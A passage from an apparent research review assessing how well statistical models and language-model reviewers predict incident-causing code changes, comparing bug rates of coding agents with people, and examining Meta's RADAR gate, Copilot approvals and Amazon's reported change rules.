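| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six examples | 0.157 | 0.779 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples | 0.135 | 0.792 | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.199 | 0.145 |

Precision is the share of flagged commits that caused an incident, and recall is the capture rate. Sonnet 4.5 and XGBoost captured almost the same share of the risky commits, but Sonnet flagged about 740 commits, a quarter of the total, while XGBoost flagged about 127.

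Sonnet would work better as a gate than its F1 score suggests. It would hold 25% of changes and catch 78% of the ones that cause incidents, which would be a respectable result at most companies. But its precision of 0.157 depends on the share of risky commits in the sample, which was one in 20. At Meta's base rate, one in 170 of the changes it flagged would be risky.

The researchers also retrained XGBoost without some of the features:

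| Features used | F1 |
|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.846 |
| Without code-level features | 0.781 |
| Without change-level features | 0.848 |
| Without qualitative features | 0.832 |
| Code-level features only | 0.809 |
| Qualitative features only | 0.743 |
| Change-level features only | 0.565 |

Kurup and colleagues conclude that complicated code is a better sign of risk than a large change. The gap between 0.809 and 0.565 supports this, but the smaller differences mean little because the full model's F1 score varied by about 0.07 from one part of the test to another.

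### Reasons to doubt the 0.846

At Prime Video, XGBoost flagged 4.3% of commits and caught 79% of those that caused incidents. Meta's best model, trained on 855,282 changes, caught 26% when flagging a similar share of changes. Prime Video's problem may be easier, but the gap is large enough to justify a closer look at the test.

The sampling is one concern. The researchers ranked software packages by how many incident-causing code reviews they had and kept the top 40, but they don't explain how they chose the 2,831 safe commits. If some of those came from other packages, or from the same packages in different proportions, a classifier could score well by recognising the package. They also say that about 5% of production commits cause an incident, which is 30 times Meta's rate. Commits from the packages with the most incident-causing reviews may not resemble commits from other packages.

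Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) show in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* that scores can depend heavily on the choice of safe examples. They tested eight methods for spotting commits that introduce security flaws, using PR-AUC, which averages precision over all capture rates. On Linux, the methods averaged 0.805 when the safe commits were all fixes for flaws, and 0.016 when the researchers included ordinary commits. Part of the drop occurs because flawed commits make up a much smaller share of the second set, so random guessing would score about 0.005 there, compared with 0.53 on the first. But the best method on the first set scored no better than chance on the second.

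The way Kurup and colleagues divided their data is a bigger problem. They used random ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the commits into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. A model can therefore learn from commits made after the ones it is tested on. Commits from the same incident can also be in both the training and test data. The 40 packages had 100 incident-causing code reviews, but the data set has 149 risky commits, so some reviews probably contributed more than one.

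The code-level features could still give the model location indirectly, because a file with 1,412 lines, 63 methods and a particular number of blank lines is almost unique. Decision trees are good at picking out narrow combinations like this. If the training data includes a risky commit to that file, the model can flag other commits to it without having learned anything about risk in general.

The same explanation would fit the poor result for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight and so can't pick out one file. Its F1 score of 0.145 is barely above the 0.095 that flagging every commit would get, yet Meta's regressions work well. Risk often depends partly on combinations of features that a regression misses, but that innocent explanation rarely accounts for the difference between a nearly useless model and a nearly perfect one.

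The ablation adds to the suspicion, because type of change and style violations alone gave an F1 score of 0.743. Spacing and import order seem far more likely to indicate which team wrote a file than which commits will take down a service.

XGBoost also scored 0.771 on public data from 14 Apache projects, but the researchers shuffled that data in the same way. They list a test in date order as future work. *KG-Commit* notes that models of this kind get worse over time, so the 0.846 is best treated as an upper limit until somebody runs that test.

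### Meaning or location?

Neither study cleanly compares what an edit does with where it is as predictors of outages. The Prime Video study had no location-based predictor to compare against, because the researchers excluded the files' history. They may also have included information about location by accident.

Both models compared at Meta used information about the change and about its location and history. The regression used the incident record and the critical-service label. The language model's input included the edited lines and their file names, and its training data showed which of those files had caused incidents. It could have learned that edits to a certain folder tend to cause incidents, which would be a way of using the files' history. Its input also included the title and test plan, so it could have used the fact that an author wrote almost nothing about testing. Abreu and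 colleagues don't report results for a version without the file names.

The result at the second organisation is the best evidence that the model learned more than a list of dangerous files. The model kept its lead there, even though the code was different and remembered paths would have been little use. General words in a path, such as "config" or "payments", could still have helped.

Some smaller models seem to ignore what an edit means. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReDef*, tuned several on 13,432 edits to C and C++ functions, including 3,164 that developers later reverted because of a defect. They then tested two of the models with the added and deleted code swapped, which reverses each edit. A model that understood the edits should have done much worse, but both models' F1 scores changed by less than 0.002.

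These models had little predictive skill to begin with. The best F1 score was about 0.40, and flagging every edit would have scored about 0.38. Meta's tuned model did far better than chance, so it may well use information that these models missed. The swap would be an easy test to run on Meta's model.

Two banks have combined text with records and found both useful. Royal Bank of Canada's *SENTRY* finds the 100 past change requests worded most like the new one and adds points for each that caused an incident, with more points for more serious incidents. This text score was the fourth most important of 28 inputs, slightly behind a label for the bank's most critical applications. In a test with only 35 causes of major incidents, the whole model captured 63% of them, against 20% for the old questionnaire.

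*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 175,000 change tickets at the Dutch bank ING, 2.4% of which caused a high-priority incident. Written descriptions and information about the team were among the strongest predictors, and the trained model outperformed the bank's rule-based score. Both banks used people's descriptions of their planned changes, so the results give little evidence about whether reading the code helps predict outages.

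Meta now combines the two approaches. Abreu and colleagues added the language model's score to the regression as an input, but did not report how much it helped. Meta wrote in 2025 that its current score is based on both the code and its metadata. The review page that Liu and colleagues reproduce shows the language model's assessment alongside warnings that the same files, or others in the same folder, have caused incidents before.

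### Can the model point to the dangerous lines?

If a model bases its score on a fault, it might be able to show a reviewer where the fault is. Liu and colleagues measured which parts of a change the model gave most weight to and highlighted the top two blocks of edited lines. In 53.85% of cases, the highlights included a line that had caused the outage. They covered 26% of the edited lines on average.

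That is perhaps twice as good as highlighting a quarter of the lines at random. The sample was small, and most of the published percentages are consistent with a test on 26 outages. Of the 55 engineers who left feedback, 48 were negative. Some complained that the tool highlighted boilerplate or generated code. The highlights also don't show whether the code raised or lowered the score.

The tool never highlights test files, on the grounds that they rarely cause outages. This is sensible for finding the immediate cause of an outage, but it means the tool would never flag a deleted security test.

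### What newer models can do

The language models in these studies are old. Meta's descended from the Llama 2 generation of 2023, and Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025. Tests of 2026 models show a large improvement in finding faults, but they don't measure how well a model ranks changes by their chance of causing an outage.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, while Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. The bugs that people had discovered only after the merge are the closest match to the faults that cause incidents, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of them. More serious bugs were easier for the AI reviewers to find.

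Every change in the test had a bug, so the test can't show how often Opus 5 would raise a false alarm. The model made about six comments per review, so a gate that held every change with a comment might hold nearly all changes. The researchers also left out human review comments on files other than source code when they collected bugs, so the benchmark provides little evidence about CI configuration or lockfiles.

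On 800 changes to a large company's private code, the reviewers' detection rates fell by up to 25.5 percentage points. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer had to know the project, check other files or run the program. Even the most capable reader will miss many of these unless it can also explore the code around the change. Opus 5 could do so in this test, at about $3 per review. Reviewing all 181,052 changes in Meta's test this way would cost about $540,000, so it makes sense to use a cheaper score to choose which changes get a full reading.

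In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested tools on 77 changes that broke existing behaviour and 77 that didn't. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 had an F1 score of 0.525. The researchers' tool, which writes tests and runs them on the old and new versions, scored up to 0.6125. These scores are hard to interpret because flagging all 154 changes would have scored 0.667.

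In a more informative trial on ordinary work, the tool examined 1,459 recently merged changes and found nine reproducible bugs, eight of which the maintainers confirmed. It took about 15 minutes per change, or roughly 46 hours of machine time for each confirmed bug.

False alarms remain the main obstacle to letting any of these reviewers block changes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six language models on short functions. It estimated that if 10% of the code were faulty, 34.7% of the functions rejected would be correct when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. If the same error rates applied to outages at Meta's base rate, about 97% of the rejected changes would not have caused an incident.

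## Do these findings hold for changes written by agents?

The models that best predicted incidents at Meta were trained on changes made before coding agents were common. No published study appears to have tested such a model on incidents caused by agents' changes, so the case for reusing one depends on what its predictors measure. Predictors that describe the file should still work for agents' changes, but most of those that describe the author or the review need replacing. Studies of agents' pull requests suggest that agents' ordinary bug rates are not far from people's, but these studies count fixes, reverts and comments, not outages.

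### Which predictors survive a change of author?

| Predictor | What it means for an agent's change | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Service role | The same as for a person's | Keep |
| Past incidents in the file | Nearly the same | Keep |
| Size and spread | Depends heavily on which agent wrote it | Recalibrate for each agent |
| Author's experience | Describes an account, or a developer who may not have written the code | Replace |
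| Time taken | Mostly computing speed | Drop |
| Number of reviewers | Often zero, whatever the risk | Treat with caution |
| Length of the test plan | Mostly the agent's writing habits | Drop |

The findings on service role apply to agents' changes almost by definition, because a broken login service locks out the same customers whoever broke it. The findings on a file's incident record are slightly less certain to apply, because the record partly reflects people's weaknesses. An agent may have no trouble with a file in which engineers kept confusing two similar settings, but may fail in a file that depends on a rule nobody wrote down because every engineer knew it. Agents can also make the record less accurate by editing many files at once, because Meta's flag marks every file in a change that causes an incident.

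Author experience is a more problematic input when agents write the changes. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that OpenAI Codex's commits appear under the developer's own login and that fewer than 2% carry any sign of the agent. A risk model would credit those commits with the developer's experience, even if the developer had never opened the file. An agent with its own account would look like the most experienced engineer in the company because of its thousands of past edits. The underlying AI model can also change overnight while the account name stays the same. A better input would be the same agent version's record on the same kind of task.

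Losing the experience measures may not make predictions much worse. Kurup and colleagues note that size and complexity were the strongest predictors in earlier research and that experience only supplemented them. In Meta's change-level model, the measures of people also carried far less weight than past incidents.

Size still matters, but the same threshold won't work for every author. In a 2026 comparison of five agents, the median change modified 52 lines for people, 63 for Codex and 495 for Claude Code. A limit that flags only unusually large changes by people would flag a large share of Claude Code's changes.

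The number of reviewers was already an awkward predictor at Meta, where it rose with risk. For agents' changes, it is unclear whether more review goes with higher or lower risk. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the rest. But when they compared changes within one repository and allowed for the number of files, a change with ten times as many reviews and comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. The pattern can reverse because the amount of review differs between projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. A count of zero can therefore mean that a change was trivial or that nobody reviewed it.

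The number of commits may be a useful replacement for the time an author spent, since a task was evidently hard if an agent needed several attempts. Within a repository, a change with ten times the commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Most changes have only a few commits, and by the same formula, a change with three commits has about 1.7 times the odds of a change with one. Review time had no clear effect once the researchers compared changes within repositories.

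### Do agents introduce more bugs?

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects with more than 100 stars. They divided each project's period of agent activity into four equal parts and sampled equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each. They used the SZZ algorithm to trace later bug fixes to the pull requests that introduced the bugs.

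Agents had the lower rate in all four parts, but only the difference in the last part was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and the effect was tiny. A standard correction for running four tests would raise that p-value to about 0.08. The results fit the rates being about the same better than they fit agents being safer. The agents' rate also fell between the second part and the third, which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest could reflect better agents or more practised reviewers. The fall could also be because people had had less time to find the bugs in newer changes.

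*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports a more favourable result for agents, based on commits. Whenever a person fixed a bug, Khosravani and Mockus checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. For Claude Code, this happened a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. The ratios for two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, were 0.38 and 0.56. Mockus also led the Meta study of path lists and statistical models.

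These ratios are probably too low, because they count only bugs that people fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the fixes for agents' faulty pull requests came from the same agent that wrote the faulty one. If agents repair their own commits as often, counting only human fixes misses most of the bugs in agents' code.

That study also provides the main evidence against agents. The researchers followed 2,012 merged pull requests from agents and 4,063 from people, in repositories with at least 500 stars, for 30 days each. They looked for later fixes to the same files, and a language model judged whether each fix repaired the pull request's change. A person who spot-checked the fixes it identified agreed with 90% of them in both groups. Fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' changes and 2.34% of the people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as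 high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The studies may disagree partly because the number of fixes can differ from the number of faults. Asking an agent for a repair takes little effort, so a team may fix small flaws in an agent's work that it would have tolerated in a colleague's. Agents are also given new features more often. Khosravani and Mockus report that these make up 43.0% of agents' pull requests and 29.4% of people's, and they probably lead to more quick fixes than routine maintenance does.

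Even if the 1.62 is right, raising the likelihood of a bug equally for every file would not change how the files rank. In the earlier worked example, raising both likelihoods by 60% increases expected harm from 0.1 to 0.16 hours for the help page and from 2 to 3.2 hours for the migration, so the migration's expected harm is still 20 times the help page's. The ranking would change only if agents were unusually bad with particular kinds of file. None of these studies breaks down bug rates by kind of file, though agents and people introduced maintainability flaws into infrastructure code at nearly the same rate.

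### Vulnerabilities and reverts

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from people. For 8,933 of them, a program scanned the added lines for patterns that suggest one of eight kinds of security flaw, such as a password written into the code or a weak method of encryption. It found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. None of the eight kinds was clearly more common in agents' changes, and two were clearly rarer: passwords and keys in the code (0.9% against 2.2%), and commands that run text as a program (0.2% against 0.8%).

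Claude Code was an exception, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its changes. Its changes were also far longer, so each had more chances to contain one. When patterns were counted per line, the differences between people and all five agents were negligible.

So agents seem to avoid some crude mistakes. But the eight kinds don't include a missing permission check, and the scan ignored deleted lines. It would not have flagged the earlier edit that switched `check_owner` from `True` to `False`, or one that removed the check entirely. These faults matter most in access-control code, and the study gives no evidence of how often agents introduce them.

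Kraishan also looked for reverts, in which somebody undoes a change, during the 90 days after each merge:

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Odds compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | 1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ reliably from people's. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. That may be true, but the agent and human changes came from different sets of repositories, which weakens the comparison. The human changes came from 810 repositories, which also contained 9,750 agent changes. The Codex figure covers 17,756 changes, so at least 8,000 of them came from repositories with no human changes. A single repository supplied 8,913 of the 33,596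 agent changes in the underlying data, more than any agent except Codex opened in total, so Codex's low rate could largely reflect the practices of one project.

The revert rates also look too high. Khosravani and Mockus found that people's commits had revert rates of 0.9% to 1.6%. A pull request can contain several commits, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Kraishan searched for revert messages among later commits to each change's most-edited file, so the count may include reverts of other people's edits when the file was busy.

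Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) conclude in *Beyond Bug Fixes* that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. They ran an automatic quality checker on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems concerned maintainability. New bugs were less common but often severe.

### How people review agents' security changes

Teams that rely on reviewers to spot dangerous changes need to know whether reviewers look harder at sensitive ones. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched agents' pull requests for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and confirmed that 1,293 were about security. Maintainers had merged 61.5% of the security changes they had closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other changes. The median security change stayed open for 3.9 hours, compared with about 7 minutes for other changes. Security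 changes drew an average of 2.5 comments, and other changes drew 1.0.

People's security changes had a merge rate of 79.2%, only 4.3 points below people's other changes. Siddiq and colleagues infer that reviewers are much more cautious when an agent works on security. The rates for individual agents make this less convincing:

| Agent | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
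| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% |

Only Claude Code has a gap close to the overall 15.8 points. Much of the overall gap arises because Codex, which has the highest merge rates, opened 65% of all the changes but only about a fifth of the security changes.

Length also explains much of the gap. Among changes with short or medium descriptions (up to 69 words), maintainers merged security changes about as often as others, and closed both within minutes. When descriptions were longer, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of the rest. Reviewers seem to respond more to the length of a change than to its subject, so a two-line edit to an access rule may get no more attention than one to a menu. This supports using a path rule, which would hold the edit to the access rule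 regardless of its length.

The sample also leaves out most changes that weakened security by accident, which are the most worrying cases, because a change counted only if its main purpose was to improve security. For example, if an agent described the edit to `check_owner` as "simplify record lookup", the search would not find it.

### A model that predicts review effort, not harm

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which agent-written pull requests will be among the 20% that attract the most reviews and comments. The study used 33,707 pull requests and facts available as soon as an agent opens one, such as the types of file, the number of added lines and whether the description contains a plan. The model combines many decision trees to score each pull request. Maintainers who examined the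 20% with the highest scores would find 69% of the high-effort changes, compared with 20% if they chose the same number at random.

The researchers also measured how well different kinds of information predicted which changes would be high-effort in repositories the model had not seen. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random high-effort change above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

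| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Description, using a language model | 0.52 |
| Description, using word counts | 0.57 |
| Number of changed lines | 0.65 |
| File paths | 0.75 |
| File paths and description | 0.80 |
| All facts available at the start | 0.83 |

File paths predicted effort much better than agents' descriptions of their changes did. Dao and colleagues take this as evidence that initial triage doesn't need complicated semantic analysis, but their language model read only the descriptions, not the edited code. The result is a good reason not to rely on agents' descriptions to predict effort, but it doesn't show that a file's location is a better predictor than what the edit does to the code.

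The full model scored 0.96 on later changes from the same data and did about as well on changes by an agent it had not seen, but its score dropped to 0.83 on unfamiliar repositories. For this task at least, a model transfers more easily between agents than between projects, so a team should refit the model on the team's own changes.

The larger problem is that the model predicts effort, measured by reviews and comments, which accumulate when someone notices a problem or has a question. If a maintainer merges the `check_owner` edit without comment, it counts as a low-effort change, even if it exposes every customer's records. A low score would be an accurate prediction of effort, because small changes rarely take much. Among changes of under 51 lines, only 3.5% of the top-scoring fifth were high-effort.

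A team could use these scores to plan its reviewers' time or to send sprawling changes back to the agent. It shouldn't follow the researchers' suggestion to fast-track simple-looking fixes unless another check, such as a path rule, has first filtered out changes to dangerous files. In their data, people merged 28.3% of the changes within a minute, and 7.1% of those, nearly 700 changes, touched critical configuration files that deserved a closer look.

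### Why the true rates may differ

Most of these studies use the same data. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents, with comments, reviews and edited lines for 33,596 of them from the more popular repositories. Studies that share this data can also share its quirks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate data. The collection covers public projects on GitHub, many of which have no live service, and it has no record of production incidents.

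Much of the work agents do is also missing from the data. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code when they combined several kinds of trace, but only 28,154 when they searched for its account name. A count of pull requests would miss 79% of the repositories in which they found Claude Code. Some of the missing work is probably counted as human in the comparison groups, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are. The missing work also differs from the work in pull requests. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified direct commits, where fixes were more common.

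The bug comparisons cover only changes that maintainers accepted, so they describe agents' work after people or automatic checks have removed some of the faults. A team that stops reviewing agents' changes shouldn't expect the same rates. Acceptance is also a poor guide to how much a changed file controls. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that documentation, CI and build changes all merge relatively easily, although a CI file controls far more than a help page.

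The bug labels in the study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues are another weakness, because SZZ often identifies the wrong change as the source of a bug. Random errors of this kind make two groups look more similar, so they could hide a real difference between agents and people.

These results also go out of date quickly. The data in most of the studies ends in summer 2025, and several of the papers appeared more than a year later. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, but people may respond by giving them harder ones. A file's role in the system changes much more slowly than agents do, which is one advantage of grading by consequence.

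A model trained on accidents gives little information about an author who chooses where to place a harmful edit, because that author can pick a file with a clean record.

### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to compare path-based and semantic scores on how well they predict harm from agents' changes. The closest result for semantic scoring is from a model that used the edited code to predict whether anyone would later modify it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite its AUC as 0.671, which is better than guessing, but most later modifications are unrelated to harm. Li and colleagues list two related questions for future research: how well file paths and other early signals predict rejection or effort, and which agents' changes survive in production.

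A company with good incident records would be in the best position to run the comparison. Its data set would need:

- Every change that agents proposed, including those that reviewers rejected, with the agent and model version taken from the tool's own logs.
- A link from each incident to the change that triggered it, as in Meta's records.
- The size of the harm, with separate measures for downtime and for lost or exposed data.
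- A path score and a semantic score for each change, fixed before release. At least one version of the semantic score should come from a model that can't see file names.
- A random sample of changes that follow the normal route whatever their scores.

The random sample matters because when a high score leads a reviewer to find and fix a fault, no incident follows, and the score looks like a false alarm. The company could leave changes that might cause irreversible harm out of the sample, but the results would then not apply to those changes.

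The data set would also have to be large. To estimate capture rates as precisely as Meta's 2023 test did, the company would need about 300 incidents. At Meta's incident rate, that would require about 180,000 changes. At the pace of Meta's RACER tool, making that many changes would take 60 weeks, even if the tool's routine chores caused incidents at the average rate. The company would probably replace the underlying model at least once in that time. It could get an answer sooner by counting rollbacks as well as incidents, though most rollbacks involve much less harm.

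## How do organisations combine these methods when agents' changes land without human review?

Meta merges some agents' changes into its shared code without human review. Each change must first pass a series of checks, including a comparison against a list of excluded code, a risk score and a review by a language model. A change that fails any check goes to a person. The changes that passed have caused very few incidents, but most of them were easy changes, so the low incident rate doesn't show what human reviewers would have caught.

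Meta calls this system RADAR. It is separate from RACER, the tool whose agents write many of the changes that RADAR checks.

### The pressure on reviewers

Meta built RADAR because reviewers were falling behind. Developers were producing 51% more changes than a year earlier, mostly because of agents, and the average change that a person landed had roughly doubled in length (up 105.9%). If both figures apply to the same developers, each now produces about three times as much code (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and Adams and colleagues saw thousands of changes awaiting review in some large groups.

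### How a change passes through RADAR

For an agent's change, the process has five steps:

1. RADAR identifies the source of the change. It separates people from automated tools, and AI tools from conventional programs that make the same mechanical edit everywhere.
2. It sends some code straight to human review: open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.
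3. It compares the change's Diff Risk Score with a threshold for that source.
4. A language-model reviewer reads the edited lines. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding logging, and for risks such as logic errors or a way around a login check. It accepts the change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. After the remaining automatic checks, the change waits for a set time before landing, and a person can still reject it.

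The threshold depends on the source:

| Source | Changes whose score qualifies | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | All | Someone has approved the program itself |
| RACER runbook on an approved list | Lowest-scoring 50% | Clean 60-day record, daily limit |
| Other runbooks and AI tools | Lowest-scoring 20% | Runbooks also need the record and the limit |
| Person | Lowest-scoring 5% | Suitable role, and a place on an on-call rota |

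A person whose change passes the checks can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also passes stricter checks, it can skip that later review too.

Agents get looser thresholds than people, probably because a runbook does one narrow job that somebody has vetted, while a person may propose any kind of change. Organisations within Meta can also set their own thresholds. One has made its threshold for automated tools so loose that it effectively skips the score and relies on the language-model reviewer.

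RADAR is stricter with people than with agents in one respect. Adams and colleagues list file blocklists, which are path rules, only for human-written changes. For agents, Meta blocks particular runbooks, including some that target sensitive areas. But a runbook for removing unused code could change files in almost any folder. If it deleted a permission check that looked redundant, only the risk score and the language model could block the change, unless that code already required an additional review. A short path list for agents would be an extra safeguard that is easy to add.

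The list of safe edits also has gaps. Added logging counts as safe, but a new line that logs a whole user record can expose personal data, much like the background job at Customer.io. RADAR also excludes runbooks with "test" in their names so that agents don't alter tests unsupervised, but a runbook called "repair failing checks" might alter tests without matching that rule.

Combining checks helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two checks each miss 30% of dangerous changes. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of dangerous changes pass both, but if they miss the same ones, 30% do. RADAR's risk score and its review both come from language models that read the edited lines, so their mistakes probably overlap. Path lists and incident records add more protection because they use different information.

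### Why each runbook needs its own record

An agent that safely does one kind of task, such as deleting unused code, may still be bad at another, such as moving a program to a new framework, so Meta judges each runbook separately. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed a minimum number of changes. RADAR would block a runbook with a history of reverts even if its edits were identical to those of a runbook without one.

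A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a runbook is safe if it makes few changes. In Meta's 2023 test data, 0.168% of changes caused an incident. A runbook with that average risk, making ten changes a day, would have a 36% chance of causing no incidents in 60 days. Showing with 95% confidence that a runbook is safer than average would take about 1,800 changes without an incident, or six months at that pace. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents, so they reveal a poor runbook sooner.

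A 60-day record could also miss faults that take months to surface, as many security flaws do. The four criteria don't mention the AI model behind the runbook, so a careful team would restart the count whenever the model changes.

Daily limits on the number of changes a runbook can make reduce the damage if it goes wrong, because engineers have fewer changes to undo when a fault takes a day to notice. The limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes, with the highest for runbooks that have established safety records.

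### What RADAR's results measure

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

These ratios don't measure the effect of removing human review, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause incidents anyway. Suppose 50,000 easy changes land without review and cause two incidents, while 50,000 harder ones cause 100. The incident rate for the easy changes is a fiftieth of the rate for the harder ones. If reviewers would have prevented one of the two incidents, dropping review doubled incidents among the easy changes, but the increase can't be seen from the ratio.

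RADAR's incident and revert rates may also look too low because the paper divides by all the changes RADAR reviewed, though RADAR landed only 62% of them. If the rest never landed, the rates per landed change would be 1.6 times as high, with incidents at about one thirty-first of the usual rate and reverts at just over half of it. Some of the rest probably landed after human review, so the correction is likely to be smaller.

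A better argument for RADAR is that there seem to have been very few incidents. If other changes cause incidents at the 2023 rate, a fiftieth of that rate means about 18 incidents among the 535,290 changes. At *SENTRY*'s average of ten minutes per review, reading all those changes would take about 89,000 hours. Even if reviewers had caught all 18 faults, they would have spent nearly 5,000 hours on each. That would be worthwhile only if the incidents were very serious, and the paper doesn't report their severity.

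Human review might not have prevented these incidents. Experts at Meta examined them, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean the experts thought a reviewer would have missed every one. This is the paper's most direct evidence on what review would have prevented, but it rests on the judgment of the company's own staff.

Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the lowest-scoring 25% of changes to the lowest 50%. RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, but the paper gives no earlier rate. Reverts and incidents stayed low throughout the rollout, although other parts of the system were changing at the same time.

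The time savings are similarly hard to interpret. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that the other changes took several times as long.

### Copilot can now approve changes

GitHub offers a simpler arrangement. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026), every review by GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve. This opinion is only advice by default, but an administrator can let Copilot's approval count towards the number that the repository requires. A new commit cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

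An enterprise can keep Copilot approvals off everywhere, an organisation can allow them for chosen repositories, and repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A team could allow `docs/` and leave out login code, migrations and workflows, so that the language model can't approve changes to those files.

The announcement describes nothing like RADAR's incident-based score, its 60-day record or its delay before landing. If a team lets Copilot approve changes to a folder of shared helpers, Copilot's review may be the only protection against an edit like the one to `check_owner`. A repository that requires two approvals would still need one from a person.

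Three other settings affect how much protection remains. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes by bots, including its own coding agent. Before also letting Copilot approve changes, a team should check whether it can approve that agent's work, because an author and a reviewer built on similar models may overlook the same faults. In June, GitHub (2026) announced that administrators can hide paths from the reviewer. This can protect confidential code, but Copilot may then approve an edit without seeing the code that depends on it.

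The third setting controls whether a person must approve CI workflows before they run on the Copilot agent's changes. It requires approval by default, but administrators can turn this off so that the agent gets test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). An agent's edit to a workflow can then take effect before anyone has reviewed it.

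### Amazon's disputed rules

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had tightened its rules after a run of outages on its shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four severe incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out. In internal documents obtained by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that the tighter rules affect roughly 335 systems, all in a group called Tier-1. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that these systems include ordering and payments.

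Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. So there is no confirmed Amazon rule specific to AI-assisted changes. The denial is consistent with the reports about Tier-1 systems, which describe grading changes by what the system controls, regardless of who wrote them.

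Amazon's account of the one AI-related incident suggests that grading changes by the system they affect makes more sense than grading them by who wrote them. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A gate on agent-written code would have missed this because a person acted on the advice. The wiki page also mattered more once an AI tool started reading it, just as help pages matter more when a company connects a chatbot to them.

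Amazon confirmed one new safeguard after a separate incident in its cloud business in December 2025. The Stack reports that the company now requires peer review for access to production, after an engineer used a role with broader permissions than expected.

### What should a high grade trigger?

Most gates respond to a high grade by asking for another reviewer, but that isn't always the most useful response. Before GitHub dropped its database columns, for example, a test with the old version of the program would have been a better check than another reader. A team could choose its response according to which property makes the change dangerous:

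| Reason for the high grade | Useful response |
|---|---|
| Much other code depends on it | Ask the owners of that code to check it |
| It runs with strong privileges | Reduce the privileges, and require a second approval |
| Nobody can undo it | Make a backup and test it first |
| It takes effect everywhere at once | Release it in stages |
| Tests would miss a fault | Write the missing test, or find a reviewer who knows the code |

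In Meta's workflow for risky changes, an author can clear a high-risk warning either by getting approval from a recommended reviewer or by adding a way to switch the new code off safely.

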